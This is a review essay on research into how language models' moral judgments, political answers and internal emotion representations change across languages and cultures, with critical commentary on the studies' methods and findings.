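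Kirgis found that, for almost every company, larger and more capable models were further from the human ratings. This is surprising if we expect better models to represent people better. But the study included only two to six models from each company, and the larger ones were often newer as well, so changes in training, rather than size, could be responsible.

### Models answering as liberals and conservatives

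Smith-Vaniz and colleagues also told the models to answer from a liberal or a conservative perspective. In another test, they gave the models short biographies of invented people, using traits associated with each side in Pew's data. One liberal character is an atheist urban planner in Seattle, and one conservative character is a Protestant who owns a hardware store in small-town Iowa. The table shows the gap between the models' average scores and those of real liberals or conservatives, summed over the five foundations using the paper's figures.

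| Instruction to the model | Gap from liberals | Gap from conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| No group named | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| Answer as a liberal or a conservative | 0.8 | 3.1 |
| Answer as an invented liberal or conservative | 1.2 | 4.7 |

Naming the political side made the models much better at imitating liberals but barely better at imitating conservatives. The biographies made the imitation of conservatives worse. On a six-point scale, the invented conservatives scored about 1.4 points higher than real ones on both authority and purity, so the models exaggerated a real difference between the two sides.

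The paper also reports these gaps as standardized effects of 2.64 for authority and 2.30 for purity. These are very large by the usual standards of psychology, partly because the models' answers varied little. The loyalty gap was almost as wide, at 1.1 points, but its standardized effect was only 0.89.

Some of the exaggeration may also come from the characters. The researchers gave them traits especially common on one political side, while the human answers came from volunteers in a 2009 study. A churchgoing store owner in rural Iowa could well be more traditional than the average conservative who volunteers for psychology research, so a high authority score may be a reasonable guess for him.

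Other studies have also found that models imitate conservatives poorly. When Abdulhai and colleagues told DaVinci2 that it was politically conservative, its answers became less like those of real conservatives than they had been by default, mainly because it gave less weight to fairness, which real conservatives value highly. The researchers suspect that the model had learned a caricature of conservatism. Münker (2025), in *Political Bias in LLMs*, gave open models political personas and found the conservative ones particularly unlike real conservatives. In He and colleagues' study of tweets, models told to write as conservatives became more negative, so a similar caricature may affect tone as well as questionnaire answers.

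### Models answering for whole countries

Researchers can also ask a model what people in a country believe. In *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models*, Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025) did this for 19 behaviors from the World Values Survey, such as divorce and cheating on taxes, and eight from a 2013 Pew survey. For open models, they compared the probabilities the models gave to opposite sentences, for example that divorce in a given country is "always justifiable" or "never justifiable". They instead asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for a number between -1 and 1.

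GPT-4o's ratings had a correlation of 0.50 with the World Values Survey and 0.62 with Pew. Llama 2 70B's scores, which came from the sentence method, had correlations of -0.33 and -0.60. The researchers warn against comparing the two kinds of score directly, and the negative correlations may be due more to the sentence method than to what Llama had learned.

Even GPT-4o's result is weak evidence that it can predict how countries differ, because the correlation combines all the countries and behaviors. People nearly everywhere condemn stealing more than divorce, so a model could do fairly well just by reproducing that pattern for every country. The researchers also replaced missing answers in the World Values Survey with 0, on a scale that starts at 1 for "never justifiable". This makes countries where many people declined to answer look stricter than they are.

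A companion study, *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues, 2025), looked at differences between countries more directly. On the World Values Survey questions, the variance was 0.075 for people's ratings and between 0.004 and 0.021 for five models' ratings. The models also failed to identify which issues divide countries most. But all five models were small and old (the largest was a version of GPT-2), so the study provides little evidence about current models.

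More capable models also misjudge the moral views of people in different countries. Researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o how the average person in each of 48 countries would answer a moral foundations questionnaire. The models overestimated moral concern in Western countries, according to PsyPost's *Scientists tested AI’s moral compass*.

Asking a model to answer as someone from a particular country often brings its answers closer to the answers people there give, but not for every country. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023), the instruction did this for GPT in 71 to 81 percent of countries, according to Pourdavood. Large gaps remained, especially for countries in the Global South.

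Pourdavood found much less change when he began the requests for advice with "I'm writing to you from" and the name of one of 12 countries. The coder's rating of Claude's position changed in only a quarter of the comparisons, and 60 percent of those changes were toward the country's real average.

He compares this with the GPT result but notes that the models, questions and prompts were different. The difference in prompts is probably the most important. Someone who mentions living in Egypt while asking for advice hasn't asked Claude to imitate an Egyptian. A model could be good at predicting what most Egyptians think and still give an Egyptian the same advice it gives a Swede. Claude presented several perspectives but leaned toward one in 61 percent of its replies, gave a clear recommendation in 30 percent, and left the matter to the person's own culture or values in only 3.5 percent. On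 gender and family, 80 percent of its replies were clear recommendations.

### Questionnaire answers and concrete cases

A questionnaire score is useful mainly if it predicts how a model will judge particular acts. *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (2024), by Nunes and colleagues, tested this by giving GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 both the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and the Moral Foundations Vignettes. A respondent who says that loyalty matters a great deal, for example, should harshly judge an employee who mocks his company. The models' judgments of the vignettes often contradicted the values in their questionnaire answers.

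People are inconsistent too. Someone can say that loyalty matters a great deal and still find the employee's jokes harmless. But if models had only the same gap between general statements and specific judgments, a model that endorses a value such as loyalty more strongly than people do should also judge violations of it more harshly than they do.

Two studies seem to conflict on how much models value loyalty. In the study by Smith-Vaniz and colleagues, models agreed with statements in favor of loyalty more strongly than either American liberals or conservatives did. In Kirgis's study, models rated disloyal acts as less wrong than the average American did. Both studies included Claude 3.5 Haiku, but they used different human samples, and Smith-Vaniz and colleagues pooled their models, so we can't be sure the contradiction holds for any single model. Still, we would expect this pattern if models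 tend to agree with general statements regardless of their content.

Abdulhai and colleagues argue that questionnaire scores carry over to behavior. They found the prompts that most raised DaVinci2's score on each moral foundation, then used them when asking it to donate to the charity Save the Children. It gave an average of $145 with the loyalty prompt, "You would sacrifice yourself for your country", and $88 with the care prompt, "You do not like to cause harm". Telling it that it was politically conservative reduced the average to $24, although loyalty is associated with conservatism and the researchers cite evidence that American conservatives donate more than liberals.

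The experiment shows that one sentence in a prompt can change both a model's questionnaire answers and its donations. It doesn't show that the answers predict the donations, and the results with the conservative prompt suggest that they often won't. Vignettes and requests for advice probably predict what a model will tell someone with a moral problem better than questionnaires do, because they are closer to what people ask.

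## Experiments that change only the language of a moral question

Someone who writes to a chatbot in Hindi rarely mentions living in India, so the language is often the model's only clue to where the user comes from. Several research teams have therefore asked models the same moral questions in different languages without naming a country. If a model's answer changes with the language, the next question is whether its Hindi answer is closer to what Hindi speakers think.

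A model's answers to a moral question can change between English and Chinese without becoming closer to those of Chinese speakers. Suppose that 60 percent of Chinese speakers would save a child rather than an old man. If a model saves the child 90 percent of the time in English and 70 percent of the time in Chinese, its Chinese answers are closer to theirs. If another model goes from 65 percent in English to 40 percent in Chinese, its answers change more, but the English ones are closer. To show that using Chinese improves the match, researchers need to compare the model's answers in both languages with judgments from Chinese speakers.

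### What can spoil the comparison

Translation can change the meaning of a question. Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, translated 460 English dilemmas into more than 100 languages with Google Translate. They paid online workers to rate the translations in 44 languages on a five-point scale. The raters gave most languages high scores, but Polish averaged 2.3 and Amharic 2.0, each from a single rater.

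A model may also be much better at interpreting one language than another. If it interprets a question with two possible answers poorly, its answers may be close to random and split about evenly, which can look like a moderate opinion.

Refusals are another problem because they limit comparisons to the questions a model answered. GPT-3 refused 12 percent of Jin and colleagues' dilemmas, and newer models refused more. Models readily chose between a person and a pet but avoided choosing between a man and a woman. To reduce refusals, the team wrote the beginning of each answer, up to the words "it should save", and let the model continue.

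Models also change their answers when a question is reworded in the same language. Jin and colleagues gave two Llama 3 models five paraphrases of the dilemmas in each of 14 languages. Answers to any two paraphrases agreed about 81 percent of the time, so rewording alone can change roughly a fifth of them. An effect of language has to be larger than that to mean much.

### Six languages and four sets of judgments

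In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared models' moral judgments in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. In the 2026 version, they tested 13 open models, including versions of Llama, Qwen and Google's Gemma. The models mostly judged whether an act was permissible or an excuse reasonable. Of the four sets of questions, two came with judgments from English speakers and one with judgments from Chinese speakers. The team translated these three into the other languages. The fourth, UniMoral, has 194 dilemmas in each language, with majority judgments collected separately from speakers of that language.

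On the questions of English origin, the models' English verdicts differed from their Spanish ones in 18 percent of cases, from their Russian ones in 20 percent, and from their Chinese ones in 21 percent. The Llama 3 models changed their answers about as often when Jin and colleagues merely reworded a dilemma. The tasks and models were different, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but wording could account for much of a shift this size.

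UniMoral comes closer to testing for a match because it includes judgments from speakers of each language. The table gives F1 scores, where random guessing would score about 0.5. The first row is the average for all 13 models on UniMoral. The other two rows are for one model, Gemma 4 26B, on translated questions about duties and about justice.

| | Arabic | Chinese | English | Hindi | Russian | Spanish |
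|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniMoral, all models | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Duties, Gemma 4 26B | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.94 | 0.13 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Justice, Gemma 4 26B | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.84 |

Farid and colleagues point out that translation can't explain the English advantage on UniMoral, but the low scores don't show that the models apply English-speaking morals to everyone. If each option were correct half the time, always choosing the first one would score about 0.33, roughly the average for Hindi. A model that judged Hindi speakers' dilemmas by American standards should do better, unless Indians and Americans disagree about nearly everything.

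Gemma seems to have failed in a more ordinary way. It did well on justice in Arabic and Hindi, so it can apparently read both languages. But its scores on duties in those languages were far below chance, which suggests that it gave almost the same answer every time or often gave no usable answer. Larger size helped Qwen models most in Arabic and Hindi, as we would expect if the smaller ones had struggled with those languages. Gemma models did not improve consistently with size.

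The UniMoral tests may also be harder in some languages than in others. Farid and colleagues describe both the dilemmas and the judgments as native to each language, which avoids translation but means that the questions differ between languages. If people agree more about the dilemmas in one language, that test will be easier, because a majority of nine in ten is easier to predict than a majority of six in ten.

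The questions of Chinese origin provide even less evidence about a match. The highest average score was 0.51, in Russian, with English, Chinese and Spanish close behind. These scores are about what guessing would produce, so the lack of a Chinese advantage doesn't show that Chinese prompts fail to bring out Chinese norms.

Farid and colleagues also examined how the best model, Qwen3.5 27B, explained its verdicts. They had another model score the explanations for ten ethical theories, and checked its scoring against an expert's on 40 explanations. Utilitarianism, which judges acts by their consequences for everyone's well-being, was the most prominent theory in every language except Hindi, where it was deontology, which judges acts by rules and duties. The team concludes that models reason similarly across languages even when their verdicts differ. The prompts may have contributed to this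 similarity, because many of them told the model which ethical theory to apply.

Hindi also stands out on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, where models answering in Hindi scored higher on purity than on the other foundations. We might expect this if the language brought out Indian values, since less WEIRD populations tend to endorse purity more strongly. In Russian, the models scored markedly lower on loyalty, and in Chinese they scored high on all five foundations.

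Farid and colleagues warn that the questionnaire answers behind these profiles may depend on the prompt and need not reflect stable values, so they rely mainly on the models' decisions. They add that the published profiles come from an earlier set of languages and that the Arabic and Russian results still have to be redone. Without scores from Indian respondents on the same items, a higher purity score in Hindi shows that the answers changed with the language, but not whether they moved closer to those of Indian respondents.

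The UniMoral dilemmas come with people's scores on MFQ-2, the newer moral foundations questionnaire, and the researchers tested whether these scores predicted the models' choices. In Arabic, Chinese and Hindi, no foundation predicted them. Care, often thought to be the most widely shared concern, did not predict them in any of the six languages. But MFQ-2 scores normally describe the person who filled in the questionnaire, and the models were given no information about the people who had judged the dilemmas, so it would have been surprising if the models' choices had followed those people's values.

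### Trolley problems in more than 100 languages

Jin and colleagues used far more human data, taken from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should save. The experiment collected about 40 million decisions, and the team used those from the 130 countries with at least 100 participants. The dilemmas cover six choices: people or pets, more lives or fewer, women or men, the young or the old, the fit or the unfit, and people of higher or lower status.

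For each language, the team calculated how often a model made the first choice in each pair. They then measured how far these six shares were from people's:

misalignment = √Σ(m − h)²

Here m is the model's share, h is the human share, and both run from 0 to 1. A perfect match scores 0, and the largest possible distance is √6, or about 2.45. The human data are sorted by country and the models' answers by language, so the team had to link them using figures on which languages people speak in each country. This gives Spanish one set of answers, although Spaniards and Mexicans may have different preferences.

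Of the 19 models, Llama 3.1 70B came closest to people, with an average misalignment of 0.55. GPT-4 scored 0.81, and GPT-4o mini was furthest at 1.45. Misalignment in a language was almost unrelated to how many people speak it. For example, Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.58 in English and 0.37 in Luxembourgish. Jin and colleagues take this as encouraging evidence that speakers of smaller languages are not at a disadvantage.

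However, guessing can improve a model's score on this measure. Human shares are averages over many people who disagree, so they are rarely close to 0 or 1. GPT-4o mini was far from people largely because it tended to choose the same way every time, saving humans over pets in 100 percent of cases. A program that chose at random would make each choice half the time, so it could never be more than 0.5 away from people on any of the six shares. Its misalignment could not exceed about 1.22, which is lower than GPT-4o mini's, whatever people preferred. If a model understands Luxembourgish poorly and answers erratically, its score may therefore improve.

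The models' choices varied between languages. When the team grouped the languages in which a model answered similarly, the groups did not look much like cultural regions. One of Llama 3.1 70B's groups included Dutch, Hausa, Tamil and Filipino, and another included English, Arabic, Chinese and Hindi. In the first group, the model gave more weight to the lives of pets than it did in other languages. One of GPT-4's groups consisted of Spanish, Tajik, Cebuano (a language of the Philippines) and Latin, which has no community of native speakers whose preferences a model could be following.

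The study doesn't establish that a model's answers in a language move toward the preferences of the people who speak it. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.38 in Chinese and 0.58 in English, so its Chinese answers matched Chinese speakers' preferences more closely than its English answers matched English speakers' preferences. That could happen even if the model answered identically in both languages, because the two populations have different preferences. The study doesn't compare the model's English answers with Chinese speakers' preferences. If that distance were also 0.38, asking in Chinese would not have brought the answers any closer to those preferences.

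Researchers could calculate this from the data that Jin and colleagues released. They would probably also want to compare individual preferences, such as how strongly people favor the young, because a single distance may not show which answers changed or in what direction.

### The language of the dilemma and the language of the reasoning

When someone asks a question in Chinese, a model usually both reads and reasons in Chinese, and either could affect its verdict. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) separated the two by adding conditions in which a model read a dilemma in one language and reasoned about it in the other.

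In one of their dilemmas, a young man's pregnant girlfriend is a recovering addict, and his wealthy parents refuse to support her unless she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents in English and sided with them in Chinese. In the researchers' illustration of the method, the verdict depends on the language the model reasons in, not the language of the story.

The study used 847 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and 1,048 Chinese dilemmas rewritten in the same style. Language models translated each set into the other language. Nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek R1 and Baidu's Ernie, then judged every story in four conditions, which paired a story in English or Chinese with reasoning in English or Chinese. The researchers set the reasoning language with instructions such as "You are a native Chinese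 speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese".

For each model, the researchers measured how much the share of storytellers it blamed changed when they switched either the story language or the reasoning language and kept the other the same. On the Reddit posts, switching the reasoning language changed the share by an average of 7.2 percentage points, and switching the story language changed it by 3.5. On the Chinese dilemmas, the figures were 6.9 and 3.3 points. Reasoning language therefore had about twice the effect, and the ratio was similar when the researchers repeated the full experiment with Google Translate.

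The models varied widely around the average. Ernie's share of blame changed by more than 20 points with the language of the reasoning, while Claude's changed by less than 3 with either language.

In the paper's counts of individual verdicts, however, switching the language of the story reversed about as many verdicts as switching the language of the reasoning, and on the Chinese dilemmas it reversed more for most models. This is compatible with the finding that the language of the reasoning matters twice as much, because that finding is about a model's overall severity. If ten storytellers go from guilty to innocent and ten others go from innocent to guilty, twenty verdicts have changed but the share of blame has not. The language of the reasoning seems to push verdicts more in one direction, toward leniency or harshness, while the language of the story changes them in ways that largely cancel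 out. For one person's quarrel, the language of the story may therefore matter just as much.

The instruction tells a model that it is a native Chinese speaker, which is close to a persona prompt, so the experiment may partly measure how the model imitates Chinese people. Asking models to answer in Chinese but apply English moral standards reduced the effect of language without eliminating it. Some models, mainly Chinese ones, also kept reasoning in Chinese when told to use English. Among models that mostly reasoned in the requested language, the ratio on the Chinese dilemmas fell from about 2 to 1.6. Reasoning in Chinese was also about a quarter as long as reasoning in English, so less deliberation could explain some of the leniency.

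Li, Kang and De Bie also estimated how much each moral foundation influenced a model's verdicts. The order of importance hardly changed between conditions. They conclude that models keep the same priorities in Chinese but judge less severely, which would make the difference easier to correct. The estimates rely on other language models to judge which foundations each story involves, and those models agreed poorly with people about purity.

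Most models moved further from Chinese judgments when they read and reasoned in Chinese, at least by one rough measure. On the Chinese dilemmas, the original answers blame the storyteller in 50 percent of cases. The models did so in about 30 percent, and most became even more lenient in Chinese. The measure is rough because the researchers derived the 50 percent from a multiple-choice test with right and wrong options, which they had filtered and rewritten. The figure probably reflects how the test was built as much as how severely Chinese people judge.

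### How people answer in a second language

People's moral judgments change with language too. Bilingual people often make more utilitarian choices, such as accepting one death to prevent several, when they consider a dilemma in a foreign language rather than their native one. Psychologists call this the foreign-language effect, and Li, Kang and De Bie cite studies that found it, beginning with one by Albert Costa and colleagues in 2014. A common explanation is that a foreign language arouses less emotion.

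The effect shows that changing the language of a question can shift people's answers without making them match the views of that language's native speakers. A Spaniard who becomes more willing to sacrifice one person when reading in English hasn't necessarily adopted English or American morals. The effect depends on the language being foreign, so an American reading in Spanish may shift in the same direction.

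Li, Kang and De Bie see a parallel in the models' greater leniency in Chinese, while acknowledging that a model is not a bilingual speaker. Like a bilingual person, a model can answer the same question differently in different languages. The parallel is weaker as an explanation, because a model has no childhood language with emotional memories attached to it. The closest equivalent is the language that dominates its training text, usually English. If that made every other language "foreign", models should shift in the same direction in all of them. Testing only English and Chinese can't show whether they do, and the Hindi results suggest they don't. Qwen's explanations in Hindi relied more on duties and less on consequences, whereas people using a foreign language tend to do the opposite.

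Another effect seen in people would predict that a model's answers match the culture of the prompt's language. *Implicit bias in digital health* notes that the language of a survey interview can bring to mind the culture that goes with it, and suggests that prompts might affect models in the same way. Psychologists use the term "cultural frame switching" for a similar change in personality. UOC's *ChatGPT changes its personality in response to the language used*, a summary of research presented at a 2025 conference, reports that ChatGPT shows different personalities in different languages. Its personality also changed when it conversed in English with speakers from different countries, so the effect doesn't require a change of language. The researchers describe the results as national stereotypes.

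In *Large language models can replicate cross-cultural differences in personality* (2023), GPT-4 took a ten-item personality test as an American or a South Korean, in English or Korean. It reproduced the known differences between Americans and South Koreans on all five traits, although its ratings were too high on average and varied too little. But the researchers told the model which nationality to simulate, so the result doesn't show how it would answer someone who simply writes in Korean.

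### Training text as a cause

The most direct explanation for these shifts is that models learn each language from different texts. Farid and colleagues examined this with OLMo 2, whose training data is public, by searching the data for exact phrases from the model's moral explanations. Of the web pages that matched English answers, 97 percent were in English, and of those that matched Chinese answers, 89 percent were in Chinese. However, only about 3 percent of the text in the English answers matched, with similarly low overlap in other languages, and a shared phrase doesn't show that a page influenced the verdict.

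Evidence of cause is stronger in politics. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) examines how governments affect models through the news they control. In an audit across countries, models' answers favored governments more in the languages of countries with less media freedom. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that this is only a correlation. Such countries differ in many other ways, and their governments might simply be more popular.

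They therefore examined China more closely by training a model further on news scripted by the Chinese state, on other state-controlled media or on general web text, and testing it at ten points during training. Training on state-coordinated media made the model's answers about China's institutions and leaders more positive. Because the researchers chose the added text, this is evidence that the text caused the change, at least for the model they trained. Two audits of commercial models then found the same pattern, with the models answering more positively when asked in Chinese than when asked the same questions in English.

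The audits in the *Nature* paper date from 2023 and 2024, but a later one suggests that the pattern has persisted. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* describes a test of GPT-5.5 on politics in 38 countries. The researchers chose countries that are home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of their language, so that each language is clearly associated with one country. They asked each question in that language and in English. The less open a country's media, the more often the answer in its own language was more favorable to those in power than the English answer.

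Testing one American model in every language also helps separate the effect of the language from the effect of the developer, which are usually mixed together. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* compares models from different regions and notes that a developer's region affects its choice of training data, the languages it supports and its rules about acceptable answers. Differences between a Chinese model answering in Chinese and an American model answering in English could come from any of these. GPT-5.5 has the same developer in all 38 languages, so the developer's nationality can't explain why its answers differ between them.

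The training experiment tested how favorably models answer questions about a government, and nobody has run the same experiment with moral dilemmas. But the mechanism could plausibly affect moral judgments too. If it does, models will move toward whatever people and institutions have published in a language, which may differ from what its speakers believe. For example, a model that praises the Chinese government more warmly in Chinese may match what the *People's Daily* publishes but be a poor guide to Chinese public opinion.

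## What the model's internal activity shows about emotion and morality across languages

A model that answers more warmly in Chinese than in English might represent warmth separately for each language, or it might use a single representation differently in each. Researchers can't tell which from the answers alone, but they can also examine the calculations that lead to an answer when developers publish the trained model.

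### How researchers find an emotion inside a model

A language model processes text in a series of layers, often about 30. After each layer, it has a list of numbers for every word or word fragment. In Llama 3.1 8B, each list has 4,096 numbers. To find anger in these numbers, researchers run many angry passages through the model and average the lists. They do the same with other passages and subtract that average from the angry one. The result is a direction, a pattern of changes across the numbers that distinguishes angry text from the rest. A new passage gets a high anger score if its numbers are far along that direction.

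A direction could track anger without affecting what the model writes, so researchers test its effect by adding it to the model's internal activity during writing. They also call this steering, although it leaves the prompt unchanged. In *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemma 2 9B to react to an emotionally moving painting. The model normally praised the painter's "raw outpouring of the soul", but with the anger direction added, it wrote, "This isn't art, it's an insult!"

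Other researchers look for individual units, called neurons, that are unusually active for one emotion. They can switch these neurons off and check whether the model gets worse at recognizing that emotion.

### Emotion directions in several languages

Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, looked for the same emotion directions in different languages. Their reference was a synthetic set of neutral sentences rewritten to express various emotions. They compared each emotion's average activity in this set with its average in eight collections of human writing, including English tweets, Spanish tweets, Hindi short stories, Italian YouTube comments, French texts for children and German plays from the 18th and 19th centuries.

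The comparison used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Average similarity ranged from 0.83 to 0.94 across versions of Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Ministral, and was about as high in the other languages as in English. The largest gap was in the base version of OLMo 2, which averaged 0.88 for English and 0.83 for the other languages.

These figures need a baseline, because the activity for any two texts may be similar for reasons unrelated to emotion. The main results compare texts that express the same emotion, such as anger with anger. Comparing Hindi anger texts with joy texts in the reference set would show how much of the similarity is specific to an emotion. In a separate and somewhat reassuring test, simple classifiers predicted the emotion from the internal activity correctly 39 to 47 percent of the time on average, which is above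 chance, and did not do consistently worse outside English.

The distances between emotions were less stable than the directions. In the instruction-tuned OLMo 2, about half the layers showed severe distortion, both in English and in the other languages. This matters for comparing cultures because many known cultural differences are about distance, such as whether surprise is closer to fear or to hope.

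Reichman and colleagues also found the main axes along which the emotions varied. The first resembles valence, and the fourth may be arousal. They interpret the third as approach versus avoidance. But anger is at the avoidance end with fear, even though anger usually prompts people to attack. The labels are therefore best treated as guesses.

To test whether the structure affects output, the team trained a small add-on for each emotion that shifted the model's activity toward it. Llama 3.1 8B then named the target emotion for 83 percent of English texts, up from 9 percent, and for 84 percent of texts in other languages, up from 8 percent. Ministral reached 91 percent in English but 79 percent in other languages. Because the team trained the add-ons to make the target word likely, the result shows that the same method of control works in several languages, but not that the word means the same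 thing in each.

The match across languages is even closer when researchers measure only positive and negative sentiment. In *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), sentiment directions from single languages had similarities of about 0.94 (for Javanese) to more than 0.99 with a multilingual direction. But a model could represent positive and negative sentiment the same way across languages and still represent pride or shame differently in each.

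### Comparing the structure with human ratings

Wu and colleagues come closer to testing whether the shared structure is human, because they used people's ratings in two languages. They studied Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activity into thousands of simpler features. They recorded which features were active for words associated with 26 emotions in English and Chinese, and used the features to predict how people had rated the valence and arousal of 13,915 English words and 11,310 Chinese words.

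Features from both languages' emotion sets predicted the ratings about as well as all the features together. Features outside both sets predicted them less well. Predictions were also less accurate when the researchers trained the predictor on one language and tested it on the other.

Many features could be in the shared set by chance. In one Gemma setup, the English set had 8,249 of roughly 16,000 features and the Chinese set had 7,947, so two random selections of those sizes would have about 4,000 features in common. The weaker prediction across languages is also ambiguous, since English and Chinese speakers may rate some words differently. Checking how well English ratings predict Chinese ratings of the translated words would show how much accuracy the model could have achieved.

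### What transfers from one language to another

A direction in a model's internal activity can also represent a task. Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models*, showed models five texts with emotion labels and averaged the activity in 20 attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between words. They then added this average, called a function vector, to the model's activity as it labeled a new text without examples. On Chinese texts, the F1 score of Qwen3-8B rose from 18.4 to 43.5 with a vector from Chinese examples and to 44.2 with one from English examples. The vectors from the five languages tested were also very similar to each other, with similarity scores of 0.94 to 0.96 in Qwen.

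These vectors mainly carry the instruction to name an emotion. In one test, the prompt included irrelevant labels such as colors. For a sentence about someone's heart dropping, the model answered "yellow" without the vector and "fear" with it. The vector usefully corrected the answer, but the result shows little about how the model represents fear.

The vectors may leave out what is specific to a language. On German texts, prompts with five German examples scored 64.1, while prompts with five English examples scored 45.2. Vectors made from German examples scored 41.9 on the same texts and vectors made from English examples scored 44.1, so the German examples no longer had an advantage.

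Studies of individual neurons find much less in common between languages. In *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, Zhao, Koehn and colleagues (2026) studied four models that process speech. For each emotion in each of eight languages, they identified the 0.5 percent of neurons that responded most selectively. They measured the overlap between two languages' sets by dividing the number of shared neurons by the number in either set, and the result was mostly below 0.10. However, random sets of that size would overlap by about 0.0025, so even a small overlap can be far above chance.

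Neurons found using one language also had some effect in others. In Kimi-Audio, the researchers switched off neurons found using English speech and tested the model on French, German, Persian and Russian. Accuracy on the matching emotion fell by 12.8 percentage points more than when they switched off neurons for other emotions. The difference was only 3.6 points for neurons found using Moroccan Arabic, and 19.3 points for a set chosen using all eight languages. Zhao and colleagues estimate that, depending on the model, 30 to 59 percent of the emotion-related variation in the most selective neurons is common to all the languages.

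The remainder may not be cultural. The data for each language came from a single collection of recordings, some acted and some natural, and this difference explained the similarities between languages at least as well as their relatedness did.

*Lost in Activations* (Singh, De Clercq and Lefever, 2026) examined emotion-sensitive neurons in XLM-RoBERTa, the multilingual model from the 2023 work on emotion words, in Arabic, Dutch, Japanese and Slovenian. About 15 percent of these neurons responded in all four languages, and 35 percent in only one. Arabic had 111 single-language neurons and Japanese had 98, but Slovenian had only 13. Zhao and colleagues cite the study as evidence that emotion neurons found in one language fail to generalize to others, but its results are more mixed. The researchers also did not switch any neurons off, so they can't say which ones the model needed.

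The model was trained to classify emotions using only English examples. The neurons that respond in every language may therefore represent emotion as English speakers label it, and the model may be applying those labels to Slovenian.

### Moral foundations inside the model

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) applied similar methods to the five moral foundations in 14 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. They built each direction from about 200 short scenarios, comparing violations of one foundation with violations of other foundations or of ordinary social conventions.

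The layers where the moral foundations were easiest to find varied by model. In Llama 3.1 8B, the features most similar to the moral directions were in the middle layers, around 15 to 19 of 32. In Qwen2.5 7B they were in the early and late layers, and in a larger Qwen3 model they were in the last layers.

The researchers then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labeled by moral concern. The directions matched these labels modestly in all seven base models. Posts about a foundation tended to score higher along its direction than the comparison texts did, with a separation of 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations. The separation was typically largest for authority (a median of 0.39) and smallest for loyalty (a median of 0.24). At 0.24, the two groups of scores overlap heavily. These are the best results for each model, since the researchers chose the layer with the widest separation.

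Intervening with these directions had clearer effects. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, adding the foundation's direction raised the model's MFQ-2 score for it nearly in proportion to the amount added, and subtracting the direction lowered the score. Some interventions also changed the model's answers about how conservative it was. The directions therefore affect questionnaire answers, but those answers often predict a model's judgments of particular acts poorly.

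Because the base models already had these directions, Yu and colleagues conclude that moral structure comes from the original training text and that later training rearranges it. The rearrangement differed by developer. Instruction tuning increased the separation for care in Llama 3.1 8B but reduced it for all five foundations in Qwen2.5 7B.

The researchers also argue that the separate directions support the view that morality has several foundations, rather than one based on harm. This argument is less convincing, because they sorted the scenarios into five groups before looking for differences between them, and the same method would probably find a separate direction for each of five sports.

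*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) doesn't compare languages, and it calls it an open question whether a moral direction found in English would work when the prompt is in another language. Farid and colleagues suggest that models apply much the same moral abstractions in every language, but their evidence comes from the models' written explanations.

### A common human structure or an English one

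Similar emotion directions across languages could mean that people everywhere organize emotion in similar ways and that models learn this from each language's text. Universalists would expect people to share this organization, and many constructionists would accept it for valence and arousal. Alternatively, a model could learn the structure mainly from English and fit other languages into it.

*Target-Language Generation in Multilingual Models* (2026) reviews evidence that early layers are the most specific to the input language and late layers to the output language, with more language-neutral activity in between. Xue and colleagues cite several studies in which these middle layers were biased toward English. A middle layer could be independent of any one language's vocabulary and still distinguish emotions the way English does.

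High average similarity can't show which explanation is right, because both predict it. Researchers would need to look at emotions that people in two cultures are known to organize differently. For example, if Japanese speakers rate pride as less pleasant than Americans do, a model that has learned Japanese emotion should reflect that difference in where it places the Japanese word, while a model with an English structure would keep it near the English word. Wu and colleagues have suitable human data for this test, but they report overall accuracy on valence and arousal, the dimensions on which languages differ least.

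Another test would be to train otherwise identical models on different mixtures of languages. If a model trained only on Japanese developed the same arrangement as one trained mostly on English, English could not be the cause. The single-language models in the 2023 study don't provide this test, because they differed in more than language. Researchers could also test whether adding the direction for an emotion with no English equivalent, such as the Korean *han*, to a model's internal activity produces writing that Koreans recognize as *han* or only as ordinary sadness.

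Such tests should examine the relations among emotions as well as each emotion separately. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) points out that successful transfer of single directions doesn't prove that the relations among a group of concepts stay the same. The paper is about text and images, but the same reasoning applies to languages.

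### The same structure with a different tone

Even if a model's arrangement of emotions matched Japanese ratings perfectly, the model might not write like Japanese people. The arrangement shows how anger relates to fear, but not how often the model expresses anger, about what, or in whose company. Two people can agree on what anger is even if one expresses it more often than the other.

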